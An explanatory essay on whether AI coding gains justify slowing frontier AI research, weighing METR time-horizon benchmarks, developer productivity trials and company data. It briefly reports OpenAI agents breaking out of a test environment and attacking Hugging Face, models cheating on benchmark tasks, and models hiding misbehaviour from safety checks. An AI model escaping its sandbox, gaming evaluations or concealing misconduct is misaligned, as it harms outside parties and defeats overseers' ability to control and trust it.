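# Do AI Coding Gains Justify Slowing Frontier AI Research?

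## The argument from coding gains to a slowdown

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, do most of that work, and they now use AI for much of their programming. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some researchers and executives conclude from such gains that frontier AI research should slow down. Others accept the gains but reject the conclusion, and most of the disagreement is about the steps that connect the two.

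The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He cited the attack and a sharp acceleration in AI progress, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building its own successors. According to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day.

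### How companies build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process of developing an AI model into stages. Developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, on billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve later guesses. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

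Developers then adapt the model through further training, called post-training. They may train it on chosen examples of good work, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure rewards the good ones. People can judge the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a computer often can too, for example by running tests on the code. This automatic checking helps explain why coding was among the first skills to improve so much. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can also produce practice problems in bulk for code and mathematics, keeping only those whose answers pass a check. Between rounds of training, developers evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. When they are satisfied with the results, they combine the model with other software and release it.

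This account leaves out most of the expense. Before a company commits to a final training run, it tries ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind its released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. Most of the cost of AI research is therefore exploration. Someone has to think of each experiment and program it, and it needs chips to run on.

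### Coding agents and self-improvement

The amount of coding in this work varies by task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks frontier research into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Building code and datasets is mostly coding. Researchers also write code to repair a crashed training run or plot results. Deciding what to work on involves hardly any coding.

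In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 hunt for small efficiency gains within known methods and 200 look for new methods. Both groups spend much of their time writing code. Early in 2026, Ball thought models could not yet come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. People in the field call this ability research taste, and whether AI acquires it matters a good deal.

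A coding agent is a language model with tools to edit files, run programs and read error messages. A person gives it a goal, and it drafts a plan, changes some code, runs it, checks the result and tries again, for minutes or hours. It may also start other agents to do parts of the job. In an example from Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days an engineer would normally have needed.

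Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the term covers very different things. It can mean that AI makes human researchers faster, or that an AI system designs and trains its successor without human involvement, which is "full" recursive self-improvement. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, calls these weak and strong recursion, and compares the weak kind to smiths using iron tools to make more iron. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor unaided by the end of 2028, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*.

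### Slowdown, pause, pacing and ban

Slowdown is the broadest of these terms and covers any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier models become more capable. A pause temporarily stops the training of more capable models. Pacing lets training continue at a rate that safety work can match. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. A ban forbids a kind of system and sets no end date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed it. The statement set conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it did not call for a permanent ban.

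Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the present ones, though people often take "slow down AI" to mean switching off ChatGPT. Wanting a slowdown is also different from wanting the means to have one later. The employees' letter and Anthropic both ask for the means, and Anthropic adds that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

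### The seven steps

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find three claims in the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. An argument that starts from coding has further to go. In full it runs:

1. AI coding ability is rising fast.
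2. This yields more useful software work.
3. That work speeds up AI research.
4. The speed-up will last or grow.
5. Safety work cannot keep pace at that speed.
6. Extra time would reduce risk by more than it costs.
7. A slowdown can be achieved without handing the lead to less careful developers.

Any of these can fail even if the ones above it hold. A model may do well on tests but be only modestly useful at work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into a real workplace.

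More software, in turn, may do little for research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes up a share *f* of the time in a research project and that AI makes coding *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If coding is half the work and AI speeds it up tenfold, the project goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would only make it twice as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code. The formula may underestimate the speedup because it assumes a fixed mix of work, while researchers who can get code with little effort can choose projects that use more of it.

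The speed-up might also be real but brief, since companies could run short of chips or training data, or good ideas could get harder to find. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. But step 4 does not require a self-sustaining loop. An "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last one did, is the extreme case. A doubled rate of progress, which is about what the independent evaluator METR estimated for Anthropic's models in October 2026, could outrun safety work if it continued for some years.

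The questions so far are all factual: how good the models are, how much useful work they produce, whether research goes faster, and for how long. Better data could in principle answer all of them, though the companies hold most of it.

Step 5 is a claim about safety, and the case for it is largely about measurement. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Safety is hard to quantify, in part because a model may hide its misbehaviour, and Chan and colleagues suggest that this could make safety harder to accelerate than capability. They add that human institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. However, agents can also do safety research, and they can take over routine work so that people have more time to supervise. A company can also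 watch its agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human researchers. Chan and colleagues do not settle which considerations are stronger. OpenAI is building an automated researcher partly in the hope that it will help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, but the company concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it cannot assume safety will keep up.

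Step 6 depends on values, because two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Amodei believes that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. (He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.) Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will judge the same one- or two-year delay by the number of lives that earlier cures would have saved.

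Step 7 is about politics. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but that once a rival has automated its research, the same pause could put the company several months' worth of progress behind. Evidence that the speed-up will last therefore makes a slowdown look more necessary, but also makes it harder for any one company to begin one.

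So a person can accept the coding evidence and still reject a slowdown. Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, comes close to this position in *Iron Makes Iron*. He treats METR's finding as good evidence of weak recursion and thinks that progress over the next year could be faster than anything so far. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same abilities would produce new medicines and materials, and because the companies' safety work depends on them. His objection is to a ban, though, and he supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which is the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing. The economist Noah Smith's objection applies to pacing itself. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* he reasons that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the rate of progress would delay it from 2028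 to 2030, say, and he does not believe that anyone could engineer a complete halt. Smith and Amodei have roughly the same two years in mind but disagree about what researchers could do with them.

### From coding to break-ins

Coding ability can also be dangerous without self-improvement. To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and write a program that exploits it. Much of that work is ordinary debugging done for a different purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project, so many that patching them became the bottleneck. The attack on Hugging Face also illustrates this danger.

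This danger would remain even if a shortage of chips or data ended the speed-up in research. It is less clear whether the danger favours a slowdown, because slowing the next models would not reduce the danger from those already in use, and defenders need the same skills as attackers. Pachocki, who wants slowdowns to become commonplace, says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

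Some people favour a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with coding. Martin cites users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Others fear job losses. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and presumably few of them are thinking of coding agents. These people would probably not change their minds if the gains in coding were proved to be smaller than the companies believe.

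## Benchmarks of coding ability

Most of the public evidence for step 1, that AI coding ability is rising fast, comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On most benchmarks, every model fails nearly all the tasks at first, and the best models pass nearly all of them a year or two later. Scores at either extreme do little to distinguish models, so most benchmarks are useful only briefly, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tried to solve this problem by rating models on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and most of the co-authors worked at METR, which has continued the measurements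 since.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which originally numbered 170. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 by writing custom code for a graphics chip. A computer scores all the answers.

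METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

Next, a coding agent built on the model attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated and correct their scores.

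Suppose that a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at five-hour tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to such results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half whatever the value of *k*. Here *h* comes out at 60 minutes and *k* at about 0.86, so the curve predicts 64% success on half-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks. METR would report a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Real models have about the same ratio: Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter.

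The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work by itself, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

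### From four minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for many models, using a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table shows some of these estimates, with a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
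| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes, barely longer than that of GPT-4 a year earlier. Opus 4.6, 23 months later, had a horizon 180 times as long, which is a doubling about every three months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. The uncertainty was wide, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

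Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

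The original paper, by Kwa and colleagues, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, slightly more than tripling each year. On its larger task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But growth was also faster on the old suite, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

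Time horizons are shorter at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads a horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. The 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, so they follow roughly the same curve with a delay. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon that is five times shorter is about nine months behind.

### Has progress accelerated?

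A constant doubling time is already fast progress, which is all that step 1 requires. Whether the doubling time is getting shorter matters for step 4, because an AI system that helps build its successors might keep shortening it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up on four measures. One is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models from different years can be compared. The others are METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted scores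 in the following months, then moved the cut-off forward by one data point and repeated the process. A very flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict later ones badly.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted this progress best. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the capabilities index, while the rest gained 6.

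The best description was a single shift to a faster pace, with no further acceleration. But several curves that keep bending upwards did almost as well, and Epoch AI could not rule them out. It is also unclear how much of the speedup came from reasoning itself, because in the same few months companies began to use more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out.

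WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their training at such constrained conditions, but only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The analysis dates from April 2026, too early to include most of the period in which Anthropic's internal version of the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

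### Tidy tasks and messy work

Most critics of the time horizon accept that models have become better at METR's tasks but doubt that the tasks resemble real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer must be able to score the answer, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

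Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks. If that holds more widely, messiness delays when models reach a given ability without slowing the trend. However, even the messiest tasks were only somewhat realistic, and the researchers did not rule out a slower trend across the full range of software engineers' work.

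METR's task times also need correcting because the people it times are new to each task, while most professionals work on code they know. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that measure, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer roughly one to three hours. Saying that AI can do "two days of work" is therefore misleading if the reader imagines two days of an experienced employee's time.

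Naam thinks the gap is larger than this and still growing. From figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of agents, he estimates that the agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. (The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools.) Estimates in the style of METR's chart, which he extrapolated from capability scores rather than measured directly, are 33 and 41 times higher. The newcomer effect explains part of that difference, but at most a factor of 18 if METR's repairs were typical. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the finding by Kwa and colleagues that agents improve at the same rate on messy work does not carry over to AI research, the work that matters most here.

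METR's November update addresses some of this criticism by including tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving, however. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", while the models' work a year earlier was "clearly below" it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

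### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee adds that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical accident.

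The human times also have problems. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, and METR excludes the failures from its averages. Witkin considers the sample of people far too small and unrepresentative. Such errors matter less to the trend than to any single figure, because growth is so fast. If every horizon were ten times too long and the doubling time were four months, correcting the error would make each milestone a little over a year later.

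The longer tasks in the November update should help, although most of their human times are also estimates, according to Faisal. Some forecasts based on the noisy data have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one forecaster describes predicting a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. The forecaster had begun to doubt this by the spring, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's latest figure for the best models is a working week, which is at the top of the predicted range.

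Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has run out of hard tasks only because it requires just 50% success. He argues that its tasks would still be hard enough at a threshold of 80% or 95%, and that a 50% threshold does not measure reliability. He has a point about the threshold, since a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 95% success only on tasks of about half an hour, assuming the same shape of curve as in the example above. METR says it cannot yet measure a 99% horizon, because that would require many more short tasks and a single faulty one could distort the result.

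Unreliability matters more when failures have worse consequences. A programmer who has good tests can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that passes. This helps only with tasks the model sometimes completes, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

### The trouble with scales

Benchmark scores can rank models, but they have no natural unit of ability, so it is hard to say how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is getting faster. Exam marks have the same weakness. If one student goes from 50% to 60% and another goes from 85% to 95%, both have gained ten points, but we cannot tell from the marks alone which of them learned more.

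The hours in a time horizon measure the length of tasks, and METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks got hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but got steadily harder at shorter and longer lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

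Between March and December 2024, horizons rose from four minutes for Claude Opus 3 to about 40 minutes for o1. Most of that rise took place in a range where difficulty does not increase steadily with task length, so it was probably smaller than it appears on METR's chart. The later rise, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, took place in a range where difficulty does increase steadily with length. It took 14 months, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time would be under five months.

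The objection weakens claims about acceleration more. Epoch AI tested for acceleration on the logarithm of the time horizon; if it had used plain hours, any constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration. Its index and METR's horizons agree quite well. About five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. But this agreement doesn't show that either scale is the right measure of ability. For step 1, it is mostly enough to know the order of the models and the kinds of task they can now finish.

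### Would anyone merge the code?

Another well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and tests check whether the change works. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on this benchmark and also found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time.

A project's maintainers apply a higher standard than passing the tests, because they also have to read the code later and build on it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass, because the code is poor or ignores the project's conventions. A model that passes 80% of the problems might therefore produce acceptable code for only 40% of them. Some of the rejected changes may need only a small correction, but someone still has to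 find the fault and ask for a fix.

The tests can also be too strict. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate their scores. Small differences between the leading models' scores on this benchmark are therefore very weak evidence that one model codes better than another.

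FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's own comparison the following month. That is impressive on a harder standard, but the leading model still falls short about half the time. The benchmark is too new to show how quickly models are improving on it.

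### From coding scores to research

For coding tasks that a computer can check, step 1 is about as secure as a claim of this kind can be. The best models of early 2024 struggled with ten-minute tasks, and those of late 2026 can often complete tasks that take a newcomer days. Messy work, unfamiliar code and stricter reviewers all lower the level of ability measured, but the growth would look slow only if the trend were much slower, like the one Naam reports. Models are weaker at work that depends on judgement, and there is little evidence about how well they do it.

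Step 3, that AI speeds up AI research, needs a different kind of evidence, because a benchmark measures a model working alone on one task that somebody else has chosen and described. Research also includes choosing the task, and by Amdahl's law the parts that agents do badly limit the speed of the whole. In November 2026 OpenAI put its agents' success rate for October at 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

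A benchmark score also doesn't measure how much time the model saves researchers compared with working without it. They might have finished the same task quickly by themselves, or they might spend the hours they saved checking the agent's code. The only way to find out is to measure how people work with and without AI.

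## Trials and field studies of programmers using AI

Step 2, that better coding models yield more useful software work, is hard to test by observing programmers, because those who adopt AI tend to be more productive already and use it where they expect it to help. A randomised trial avoids both problems. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, and the result surprised almost everyone, including the programmers who took part.

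### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, for $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

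Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

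Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on.

It is less clear why the programmers misjudged the effect. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly good, so they were not simply bad at judging time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, however, Rush told Davison that the study does not fully explain the gap.

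Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the slowdown, because AI might well help people who work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models in the study are also long out of date, as time horizons have since grown from a couple of hours to about a working week. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today than the slowdown, because much of the evidence about AI's effect on research still consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

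### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

Both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of it to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and doesn't speed up the rest, and the developer submits only the rest, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour,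 which probably made the problem worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data to estimate the size of the bias. Giving more weight to the tasks and developers that seem to gain most raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. The assumptions behind this reweighting deliberately favour a large effect, but the true figure could be even higher because reweighting cannot account for the 20-hour tasks that developers never submitted.

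METR concluded that it had to change the design and listed several options. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people would accept the rules. It could set the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but would drive away even more of the developers keenest on AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests looking for tasks that people were timed on before they became so reluctant to work without AI, though such data is useful only if the models have not seen the tasks in training.

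### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

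Speed and value come apart because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, meaning how much more a person gets done with AI than without it, and gives reasons to expect that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

where the old tasks are those the person would do without AI and the new tasks are those the person does with it. Suppose that a researcher's usual week of 40 hours now takes 32. She spends the other eight hours building charts and dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand, but that are worth only as much to her project as 12 hours of her old work. Her uplift on old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25. She did things that would have taken 120 hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 3. The value of her work has risen from 40 hours' worth to 52, an uplift of 1.3. If someone asks her how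 much faster AI makes her, she could truthfully say three times. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call tasks like her dashboards "Cadillac tasks".

### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports and cover people who would never agree to a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. The researchers obtained 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI and how much.

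Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. Their main estimate was a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came when a developer first took up AI, and the rest built up with use.

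The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that programmers under orders to produce more pull requests did not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features also increased more than routine maintenance did. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Quality did not visibly collapse, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat.

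Some of the gain came with more work for reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that the share of pull requests later reversed stayed flat, since that share excludes faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to change later.

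The developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about how much. Other statistical methods give average gains since adoption of 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates are hard to distinguish from zero. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, which makes it a favourable case. Even there, the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found on old, complicated projects. He and colleagues had no measure of what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

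### From lines of code to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software further through the process of getting it to customers. They combined public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been misleading because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

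The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request. The table shows the sum of their effects about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a numbered version packaged for people to use.

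| Measure of output | Output with AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The true gap between the two may be somewhat smaller, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure how much autonomous agents contributed to releases. Excluding those agents, the rise in commits is about 145%.

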